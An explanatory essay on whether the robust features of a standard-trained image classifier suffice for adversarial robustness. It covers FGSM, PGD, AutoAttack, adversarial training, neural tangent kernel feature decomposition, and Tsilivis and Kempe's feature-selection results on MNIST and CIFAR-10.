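# Do the robust features of a standard-trained model suffice for adversarially robust classification?

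## What is a robust feature, and what is being asked?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep assigning the correct class to an input after someone has changed that input by a small, deliberately chosen amount. Ordinary image classifiers mostly lack it. A network that classifies pictures almost perfectly can misclassify nearly all of them once an attacker has adjusted the pixels, even when a person sees no difference. Adversarial training, which trains the network on such altered inputs, partly fixes this, but it takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. These drawbacks are a reason to examine what an ordinary network has already learned. Some of the patterns it relies on survive an attack and others do not. If the patterns that survive were enough by themselves, one could keep them, discard the rest and have a robust classifier without adversarial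 training.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong class $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ output $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

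They found a barely visible change of this kind for every sample they tried, on every network. Random changes do far less harm, because the direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of the classifier's answers correct. Adversarial changes of roughly 0.06 on the same scale left none correct.

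Most later work fixes the maximum size of the perturbation and measures how much damage an attacker can do within that limit. The limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured in a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any single pixel, and an ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. Typical ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

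Two numbers then describe a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[f(x+\delta)=y \;\text{ for all }\; \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

An input counts as an error if even one allowed perturbation makes the classifier mislabel it. No perturbation can change the output of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, so its robust accuracy is 50% on two balanced classes and 10% on ten. Robust accuracy is therefore meaningful only above this baseline.

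### Attacks, and why weak ones flatter a model

Nobody can check every permitted perturbation of a large network's input, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by searching for damaging ones. The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $L$ the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters, it computes

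$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel in that direction by the full budget $\varepsilon$. For a two-class linear model with weights $w$, this is the worst-case perturbation. It shifts the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error of a logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

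A deep network is only approximately linear near $x$, and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and after each one moves the result back inside the permitted region $x+\mathcal S$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

The gap between the two attacks can be large. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The differences between these three results come only from how well each attack searches for adversarial examples.

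An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true adversarial loss and the loss that attack causes. They found that the apparent robustness of several published defences was largely obscurity. Using stronger attacks, they reduced the measured robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence from 75% to below 10%, and that of one defence on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 75% to zero.

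This can happen simply through rescaling a network's output scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but it pushes the probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this on a published model and built AutoAttack partly in response. AutoAttack runs two improved versions of PGD (one with a loss that is unaffected by such rescaling), an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. The model fails on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds.

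On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13. One model scored 89.48% under one of AutoAttack's component attacks and 0.00% under the full ensemble. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model dropped much less, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had already observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most papers proposing defences are soon shown to be wrong. AutoAttack then became the usual test, and by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard used it to score more than 120 defences.

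### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

A standard model is one that minimises ordinary loss on unaltered data. Adversarial training replaces that objective with the loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the parameters on the adversarial versions instead of the originals. The quality of the inner attack matters here too. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets overfitted to that attack and had no robustness against PGD. Their CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training, so the 87.3% quoted above means that the method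 lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points while improving robustness.

Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation, which means adding to or altering the training inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) describe a popular view that it is the "ultimate" form. Common augmentations, such as shifting or cropping an image, imitate variation that the test set is likely to contain, whereas adversarial changes hardly ever occur naturally. Goodfellow and colleagues also stress that new adversarial examples must be generated as the model changes, because a perturbation that fooled earlier parameters may not fool the current ones.

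### Features scored as classifiers

In much of the literature a "feature" is the activation of a neuron, often one in the last layer before the output. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, use a wider definition, and it is the one that matters for what follows: a feature is any function of the input that one can score as a classifier in its own right. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature $\phi$ returns a single number and its sign is the prediction. It is ρ-useful and γ-robust when

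$$\rho=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{\mathrm{sign}\,\phi(x)=y\}\big],\qquad \gamma=\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\mathbb 1\{\mathrm{sign}\,\phi(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where $\mathcal B$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. So ρ is the feature's clean accuracy and γ its robust accuracy. With $k$ classes the feature returns $k$ numbers and the largest one decides:

$$\rho=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1\{\arg\max_i\phi_i(x)=y\}\big],\qquad \gamma=\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal B}\mathbb 1\{\arg\max_i\phi_i(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

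A feature is useful if its ρ is higher than guessing the most common class would achieve. A useful feature is non-robust if its γ is about zero.

A small example, adapted from a model in Tsipras and colleagues' paper, shows how far the two scores can diverge. The input has one strong coordinate, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has 10,000 weak coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.04 times the label and variance 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.08.

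| Feature | Accuracy without attack (ρ) | Accuracy under attack (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| The strong coordinate | 95% | 95% |
| One weak coordinate | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of all 10,000 weak coordinates | 99.997% | 0.003% |

The attack moves the strong coordinate from 1 to 0.92, which doesn't change its sign, so its prediction stays the same. The attack also shifts the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.04 to −0.04, which hardly affects any single one. But averaging the weak coordinates removes almost all the noise, so the sign of the average nearly always matches the sign of the mean. The average is therefore nearly always right without an attack and nearly always wrong under one. Standard training favors using the average because it is almost five points more accurate than the strong coordinate on clean data.

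The table also brings out how these definitions differ from the older ones of Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They first rescale each feature to mean zero and unit variance, and then measure its correlation with the label instead of its accuracy:

$$\mathbb E[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

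Correlation depends on both the direction and the strength of a feature, while accuracy depends only on its direction. Suppose a feature points the right way with strength 2 on 30% of inputs and the wrong way with strength 0.5 on the other 70%. Its average correlation is positive, so it counts as useful under Ilyas and colleagues' test, even though it is correct on only 30% of inputs. The cut-offs for robustness also differ. A single weak coordinate from the table is non-robust by correlation, because the attack makes its average correlation negative, but it has some robustness by accuracy, because its accuracy under attack is 48.4%, well above zero. Tsilivis and Kempe use accuracy mainly because it extends directly to more than two classes, and they treat any accuracy clearly above zero as some robustness. This standard is lenient, because a two-class feature can meet it and still do worse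 under attack than random guessing.

Robustness is a matter of degree. The score γ can lie between zero and ρ, and it depends on the budget. For example, the strong coordinate is highly robust at ε = 0.08 but useless once ε exceeds 1. So it makes little sense to ask for *the* robust features of a model, but one can rank the features by γ at a fixed budget and choose how far down the list to go. Tsilivis and Kempe do this with FGSM scores on held-out images, at the usual budgets of 0.3 and 8/255.

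Any such ranking can mislead. An FGSM score is only an upper bound on robustness, so a feature may rank high because the attack on it was weak. Each feature is also tested against an attack aimed at it alone, whereas an attack on a classifier that adds several features together targets their sum. In an extreme case from the table, 10,000 coordinates that each have a robust accuracy of 48.4% combine into a feature with almost no robust accuracy.

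### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose a standard model's prediction is a sum of features, $f(x)=\sum_i\phi_i(x)$. Feature selection keeps a subset $S$ of them, exactly as the model learned them, and predicts with $\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)$. The main question here, the selection question, is whether some subset gives good robust accuracy while keeping useful clean accuracy. Tsilivis and Kempe found that the answer was largely no for the models they tested.

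Selecting the robust features works in the toy example. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear classifier (a soft-margin support vector machine) trained on this data has more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Deleting its weights on the weak coordinates leaves a classifier with 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy, as long as the strong coordinate has a positive weight. Adversarial training reaches the same accuracy. Selection is harder in a trained network, where the features are not already separated and no single feature holds nearly all the information needed.

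The retraining question asks whether one can fit something new on top of a standard model's features, such as fresh weights or an extra layer, possibly with adversarial examples. An MNIST experiment by Tsipras and colleagues is closer to retraining than to selection, although it involved no adversarial training. They picked the pixels that correlate relatively well with the label and trained a new linear classifier on only those pixels, using standard training. The classifier was robust, and including more pixels raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Because they learned the weights after choosing the pixels, the experiment does not show whether deleting parts of a finished model would have worked as well.

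Another question is whether the training set contains enough robust information for any method to succeed. CIFAR-10 contains at least some, since adversarially trained networks get well above the 10% floor using the same labelled images. Ilyas and colleagues' altered training set, on which standard training produces a fairly robust classifier, is further evidence. How much is enough depends on the clean and robust accuracy required. In the toy example, no training method can produce a classifier with 99% clean accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy, but 95% on both is achievable.

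If selection succeeds, it also answers the other two questions, because a robust classifier on top of the standard features then exists (give the kept features a weight of one and the others zero) and the data must have contained the information. If selection fails, both other questions stay open. The network may have learned the right patterns and mixed them badly, or it may never have learned them although the images contain them. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) still lists two problems as key: how to tell which features are both useful and non-robust, and how to replace them with robust ones without losing accuracy. Selection only removes non-robust features, so if the remaining features cannot make up the lost accuracy, the replacements have to come from further training.

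## How can the features of a standard-trained network be separated?

Feature selection requires a model whose prediction is a sum of parts that one can score and delete separately. A deep network does not have this form because each layer feeds the next, so deleting a neuron changes the input to every later layer. For very wide networks, though, one can write the prediction as such a sum using the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. Under the NTK, two images are similar if training the network on one also changes its output on the other.

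### From a network to a kernel

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a network with a single output. When gradient descent corrects the network's error on a training image $x_i$, it moves the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$. A small move of this kind changes the output on another image $x$ in proportion to

$$\Theta(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),$$

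which is the NTK. If the two gradients point the same way, correcting the output on $x_i$ shifts the output on $x$ as well. If they are perpendicular, it has no effect there.

In general the gradients change as the parameters move, so the kernel is different at every step of training. It stays fixed if one replaces the network with its linear approximation around the initial parameters $\theta_0$:

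$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This linearised network can still be a complicated function of the image, but it is linear in the parameters, so its parameter gradient never changes. Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Kernels, Data & Physics*, a set of lecture notes, derive what follows from this. Let $X$ be the $n$ training images, $Y$ their labels and $\Theta(X,X)$ the $n\times n$ matrix of similarities between them. With squared loss, an initial output of zero and a learning rate $\eta$ so small that training is effectively continuous, the outputs on the training images obey

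$$\frac{d}{dt}f_t(X)=-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\big(f_t(X)-Y\big),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f_t(X)=\big(I-e^{-\eta\Theta(X,X)t}\big)Y .$$

The training error therefore shrinks exponentially towards zero. For a new image $x$, the prediction at the end of training is

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y .$$

This formula is called kernel regression. The vector $\Theta(x,X)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training image. Without the inverse matrix, the prediction would be the sum of the training labels, weighted by similarity. The inverse corrects for similarities among the training images, so that the formula returns each one's exact label.

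The linear approximation is accurate when the network is very wide, because each weight then needs to change only slightly to fit the data. For a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, Cagnetta and colleagues bound how far the parameters and the kernel can drift during training, and both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. The result also requires suitably scaled random initial weights, distinct training images, an invertible kernel matrix and a small learning rate. Researchers call these conditions the kernel or "lazy" regime.

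In the limit of infinite width the kernel depends only on the architecture, and one can calculate it without building a network. Tsilivis and Kempe used, among others, a two-layer network with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. If only the first layer is trainable, its kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\Big(\frac12-\frac{\varphi}{2\pi}\Big)\,x^\top x',$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two images, treated as vectors of pixel values.

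Most practical networks are narrower and train with larger learning rates, so their kernels change. In the experiments that Cagnetta and colleagues review, the kernel changes quickly early in training and afterwards mostly in scale. They call it an open question whether the kernel regime is relevant to practical networks. Results about NTK features therefore apply directly to very wide networks and only by analogy to others.

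### Attacks computed from the kernel

If the kernel approximates a wide network well, the two should have the same adversarial examples. The kernel prediction has an explicit gradient with respect to the image, so one can apply FGSM to it directly. This requires the training data and the architecture but not the weights of any trained network, so an attacker could in principle prepare the perturbations before training starts.

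Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether such attacks also work on real networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units on all ten MNIST digits and on a two-class CIFAR-10 task, cars versus airplanes, with 5,000 images of each. They fixed the second layer at random values of +1 and −1 and trained the first by gradient descent on the whole training set, with squared loss and a learning rate of 0.01, for 100,000 passes. They ran each setting three times with different random starting weights. During training, they compared the network's loss gradient with the kernel's and attacked the network with adversarial examples computed from the network itself and from the kernel.

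The gradients were closely aligned throughout. On MNIST their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was roughly between 0.7 and 1. Two random directions in MNIST's 784 dimensions would typically have a similarity within 0.04 of zero. The kernel's adversarial examples also lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as the networks' own did. On MNIST, robust accuracy was at most about 2% against either kind, and on CIFAR-10 it eventually fell to 0% against both.

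The gradient comparison is the stronger part of this evidence. Adversarial examples often transfer between models that differ in many ways, so a fall in accuracy alone would not show that the kernel and the network are alike. However, the experiment compares whole predictions, so it doesn't directly test whether each part of the kernel's prediction has a counterpart in the network. It also covers only networks built to satisfy the theory's conditions, and outside those conditions the robustness of kernels and networks can differ. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that two other kernels, the Gaussian and the Laplacian, lose accuracy under attack more slowly than standard networks do.

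### Splitting the prediction into kernel features

The separate parts come from the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. An eigenvector $v_i$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Because the kernel matrix is symmetric, it is a sum of one term per eigenvector, and its inverse is the same sum with each eigenvalue inverted:

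$$\Theta(X,X)=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top,\qquad \Theta(X,X)^{-1}=\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i^{-1}v_iv_i^\top .$$

Putting the second expression into the kernel regression formula gives

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i^{-1}v_iv_i^\top\Big)Y=\sum_{i=1}^n f^{(i)}(x),\qquad f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\,v_i^\top Y .$$

Each $f^{(i)}$ is a kernel feature. There are as many of them as training images, and they add up exactly to the full prediction.

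An eigenvector assigns one number to each training image, so it describes a pattern across the training set. The factor $v_i^\top Y$ measures how well the labels match that pattern, and $\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i$ measures how well the new image's similarities to the training images match it. On the training images, the feature equals $v_i\,(v_i^\top Y)$, the part of the labels along $v_i$.

No kernel feature can be negatively correlated with the training labels, since with two classes the sum of label times feature over the training set is $(v_i^\top Y)^2$. A correlation test on the training data would therefore count almost every kernel feature as useful. Some features fail the more demanding test of accuracy on held-out images.

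The gradient with respect to the image splits in the same way, $\nabla_x f=\sum_i\nabla_x f^{(i)}$, so we can see how much each feature contributes to the direction of an attack. The split is exact for the gradient but not for the FGSM perturbation, because FGSM takes the sign of the total gradient, which generally differs from the sum of the signs of the features' gradients.

### A two-point example

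Suppose there are only two training images, each with a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.8 to the other:

$$\Theta(X,X)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under the two-layer kernel above, two vectors of equal length have this relative similarity if they are about 23° apart. The eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 1.8, gives the two images equal weight, and the eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalue 0.2, gives them opposite weights. Let $s_1=\Theta(x,x_1)$ and $s_2=\Theta(x,x_2)$ be a new image's similarities to the two training images. The features are then as follows.

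| Training labels | Feature with eigenvalue 1.8 | Feature with eigenvalue 0.2 | Full prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | 0 | 5(s₁ − s₂) | 5(s₁ − s₂) |
| (+1, +1) | 0.56(s₁ + s₂) | 0 | 0.56(s₁ + s₂) |
| (1, 0) | 0.28(s₁ + s₂) | 2.5(s₁ − s₂) | 2.78s₁ − 2.22s₂ |

The last row uses labels that are common when there are many classes, 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Both features contribute in this case. At $x_1$ each feature equals 0.5, and they sum to the label 1. At $x_2$ they equal 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to 0.

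With labels (+1, −1), the model must give opposite answers to two images that are 80% alike. At $x_1$ the difference between the similarities is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the formula multiplies it by 5 to reach +1, which also multiplies any small change in that difference by 5. With labels (+1, +1), the sum of the similarities is 1.8, and the formula multiplies it by only 0.56.

Suppose an attacker starts from $x_1$ and can change each similarity by 0.1. Lowering $s_1$ to 0.9 and raising $s_2$ to 0.9 reduces $5(s_1-s_2)$ from 1 to 0, below which the prediction is wrong. Lowering both similarities does the most damage to $0.56(s_1+s_2)$, but reduces it only from 1 to 0.89.

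The feature is fragile because the difference was so small before it was multiplied by 5. The multiplication itself doesn't contribute, because a positive factor leaves the sign unchanged. The same holds for larger kernel matrices. On the training images, $\Theta(X,X)v_i=\lambda_iv_i$, so the unscaled feature is proportional to its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, the unscaled feature is close to zero, and a slight change in the similarities can reverse its sign.

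In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) give a more general argument. They show that if the kernel varies smoothly with the image, a small perturbation changes the value of feature $i$ by at most an amount proportional to $1/\lambda_i$. They checked this on a one-layer linear network with 1,000 random training points in 100 dimensions, and the features with large eigenvalues moved less under attack. But this limit does not determine a feature's robust accuracy, which also depends on how far the feature's value was from zero. A feature with a small eigenvalue may also move much less than the limit allows.

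Large eigenvalues do not guarantee robustness either. The toy data from the previous section, with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, are a counterexample. For a linear model with plenty of training data, the feature with the largest eigenvalue is almost entirely the average of the weak coordinates. These all shift with the label, so together they account for far more of the variation in the data than the strong coordinate does. Yet the table in that section shows that their average has almost no robust accuracy. Whether features with large eigenvalues are robust therefore depends on the data and the attack, and one has to measure it.

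### What the kernel features of images look like

Tsilivis and Kempe made this measurement for MNIST with ten classes and for CIFAR-10 cars versus airplanes. They computed infinite-width kernels for fully connected networks of five depths and for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. For their plots, they computed the kernel matrices from 10,000 training images per task. For each of the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues, they measured clean accuracy and robust accuracy under FGSM.

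On the CIFAR-10 task, the clean accuracy of single features ranged from roughly 30% or 40%, depending on the architecture, to about 80%, and their robust accuracy ranged from 0% to about 60%. A constant guess scores 50% on both measures, so even the most robust features did only modestly better than that under attack. Many other features predicted the class well on clean images but had almost no robust accuracy. A standard model of this kind therefore relies on both robust and non-robust features, as earlier work had inferred less directly.

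Single features score much lower on MNIST because each kernel feature can predict only two of the ten digits. For each feature, $v_i^\top Y$ is a list of ten numbers, one per digit, and the new image only multiplies the whole list by a common factor. If the factor is positive, the feature predicts the digit with the largest number, and if it is negative, the digit with the smallest. Its clean accuracy therefore cannot rise much above 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. This limit applies only to features used alone, and the full sum can still classify accurately.

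In both tasks, the robust features tended to be those with the largest eigenvalues. The evidence is a trend visible in the plots, though some features with large eigenvalues were useful but not robust. The plots cover only 100 of about 10,000 features, although Tsilivis and Kempe also show individual examples of useful, non-robust features with smaller eigenvalues.

A wide network learns the label components with larger eigenvalues faster. By the training formula above, the unlearned part of the labels along $v_i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_it}$. In the two-point example, when the network has learned 90% of the component with eigenvalue 1.8, it has learned only 23% of the one with eigenvalue 0.2, which takes nine times as long to reach 90%. If the robust features have the largest eigenvalues, standard training fits them first and adds the non-robust ones later. Tsilivis and Kempe use this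 to explain why continued training can raise clean accuracy while lowering robustness. Their explanation also fits the wide CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, whose robust accuracy fell to zero during training.

The features looked fairly consistent across architectures when Tsilivis and Kempe plotted the first five features of seven kernels for one photograph of a car. Each plot showed the feature's gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the changes to the image that affect the feature most. Some features were easy to interpret: the fourth seemed to respond to the dominant colour and the fifth to horizontal edges. The useful but non-robust features looked like random noise. Within each dataset, the plots of clean against robust accuracy were also similar across architectures. This suggests that the split between robust and non-robust features depends more on the images than on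 the details of the network, at least among these fairly simple designs.

All of these features belong to infinitely wide networks. For a network of ordinary size, researchers can compute the empirical NTK, which uses the trained network's parameter gradients. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) does this for two small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock) and for Gemma-3-270M, a small language model. In the addition networks, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues aligned with the periodic functions these networks are known to use for addition. In the language model, they aligned with grammatical features such as parts of speech, and did so better than a standard decomposition of the model's internal activations. Kernel eigenvectors can therefore identify meaningful features in networks of finite width too, but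 these results do not show how well those features withstand an attack.

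## What happened when only the most robust features were kept?

In an appendix titled "Robust Features Alone are not Enough", Tsilivis and Kempe deleted the kernel features with low robustness scores and tested those that remained. They used the same two tasks as before, classifying the ten MNIST digits and distinguishing CIFAR-10 cars from airplanes, with the infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks of five depths.

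### Ranking the features and building a smaller model

For each task and kernel, the procedure was as follows:

1. Compute the kernel matrix from 10,000 training images and split the prediction into its features $f^{(i)}$.
2. Attack each feature separately with FGSM on held-out images, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.
3. Sort the features by their accuracy under this attack and keep the top $r$, with their original eigenvalues.
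4. Measure the clean and robust accuracy of the model that these $r$ features form together, then repeat with a larger $r$.

Let $S_r$ be the set of kept features. Tsilivis and Kempe build a new kernel matrix from their eigenvectors alone and use it in place of the full matrix in the kernel regression formula:

$$\Theta'_r=\sum_{i\in S_r}\lambda_i v_iv_i^\top,\qquad f'_r(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\,(\Theta'_r)^{-1}\,Y .$$

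Strictly speaking, $\Theta'_r$ has no inverse when $r$ is below 10,000, because it maps every discarded eigenvector to zero. The formula makes sense with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros as they are. Since the eigenvectors are orthogonal, this gives

$$f'_r(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top\Big(\sum_{i\in S_r}\lambda_i^{-1}v_iv_i^\top\Big)Y=\sum_{i\in S_r}f^{(i)}(x).$$

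The smaller model is therefore the sum of the kept features, each exactly as it was in the full model.

Refitting the weights of the kept features to the clean training labels by least squares would not change the model either. On the training images, the features are orthogonal and each already equals the projection of the labels onto its own eigenvector, so the best weight for every feature is 1. Getting different weights would require a different training objective, such as one that includes adversarial examples.

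The two-point example from the previous section shows what selection can do to a model. Suppose the two training images, which are 80% alike, belong to different classes. The labels are then (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other. Keeping only the feature with eigenvalue 1.8 gives

$$\Theta'_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.9\\0.9&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{with pseudo-inverse}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.28&0.28\\0.28&0.28\end{pmatrix}.$$

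Both classes now have the same score, $0.28(s_1+s_2)$. An attack hardly changes these scores, but they are always equal, so the model cannot tell the classes apart. The deleted feature, which was also the fragile one, contained all the information about the class.

### Two kinds of attack

Tsilivis and Kempe attacked each smaller model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD. They computed the perturbations both from the smaller model's own gradient (a direct attack) and from the full model with all its features (a transfer attack).

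A transfer attack tests whether deleting features removed the weaknesses that the original perturbations exploited. It does not measure robust accuracy, because an attacker who knows about the deletion would target the smaller model directly. A model can do well against transferred examples and still fail against examples made to attack it, so the direct attack matters more for judging whether the kept features suffice for robust classification.

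### The results for each task

On cars versus airplanes, keeping only the most robust features gave the model some robustness. Robust accuracy seemed to peak at a particular value of $r$, and the pattern was similar across the kernels.

One would expect robust accuracy to peak as features are added from most to least robust. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, which is low when a model has too few features to distinguish the classes well. Each further feature adds information but is less robust than the last, and eventually the added features help the attacker more than the classifier.

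Tsilivis and Kempe report these results as curves, without a table of values. In the plots for this task, both clean and robust accuracy lie roughly between 50% and 85%. A constant guess scores 50%, so there was some robustness, but it was far from complete.

Selection failed on MNIST, even though it is the simpler dataset. For all five kernels, Tsilivis and Kempe could not get non-trivial accuracy without giving up robustness. They set no numerical threshold for "non-trivial" accuracy or compromised robustness, so this is a judgement about the shape of the curves.

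| | Cars versus airplanes | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 10 |
| Accuracy of a constant guess | 50% | about 10% |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | about 1,000 |
| Numbers per image | 3,072 (colour) | 784 (greyscale) |
| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255, about 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Largest $r$ in the plots | about 14 or 30, depending on the kernel | about 30 |
| Outcome | Some robustness, with a best $r$ | No useful accuracy without loss of robustness |

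The attacks were fairly weak by current standards. A stronger attack could only lower the robust accuracy on cars versus airplanes, so the gain there may be overestimated. On MNIST, testing the same models with a stronger attack would only confirm the failure. However, using a stronger attack at the ranking stage might have produced different models.

### The conclusion and its wording

Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are unlikely to suffice for robust classification. They infer that some data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary, "at least for the models considered in our experiments".

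Tsilivis and Kempe drop this qualifier elsewhere in the paper. In the main text, they write that "in general it is not possible" to get non-trivial performance this way without compromising robustness, and in the introduction they say they have demonstrated that robust features are insufficient. The cautious version in the appendix fits the evidence better, because selection did help on one of the two tasks, and the other task covers only one dataset at one budget.

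The experiment tests only whether selecting robust features is enough. The claim that the training data must change needs further argument, because selection could also fail if the kept features have the wrong weights or the kernel suits the task poorly.

### Is the number of classes responsible?

More classes make selection harder, since a single kernel feature can predict only two of them. But the table shows that the tasks also differ in the type of image, the number of training images per class and the budget, so the number of classes may not fully explain the difference in results.

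The perturbation budget may matter a great deal, as it is nearly ten times larger on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression failed almost completely at a budget of 0.25 when telling apart just two digits, so a budget of this size can defeat a standard model even with only two classes. But the two budgets aren't directly comparable, because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and changing a pixel by 0.3 disrupts them less than it would a photograph.

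A cleaner test would change one thing at a time, for example by running the selection on two MNIST digits at a budget of 0.3, or on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tsilivis and Kempe ran neither test. In their study of other kernels, Yadav and colleagues compare each ten-class task with the 45 two-class tasks from the same dataset. That design would suit this question, but they attack complete models and do not select features.

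### Did the ranking find the best features?

Choosing the features that are most robust individually does not always produce a good set. Suppose two features equal $a+b$ and $a-b$, where $a$ follows the label and barely changes under attack, but an attacker can change $b$ greatly in either direction. Neither feature is robust on its own, so a ranking of single features would place both near the bottom and discard them, even though their sum, $2a$, is robust.

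When two kernel features have almost equal eigenvalues, a slight change in the training images can turn their eigenvectors into mixtures of each other. The sum of the two features hardly changes, but their individual robustness scores may change considerably. It's unclear how often this happens in image data, but it's less likely among the largest eigenvalues, which tend to be well separated.

The score itself is also flawed because it measures only accuracy under attack, which favours features whose predictions never change. If all pixel values are zero or positive, as in unprocessed images, the similarities in these kernels are never negative. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue then gives all training images weights of the same sign, and its feature predicts the same class for practically every image. With two balanced classes, such a feature scores 50% with or without an attack.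 It would outrank a feature with 80% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, even though its predictions carry no information about an image's class.

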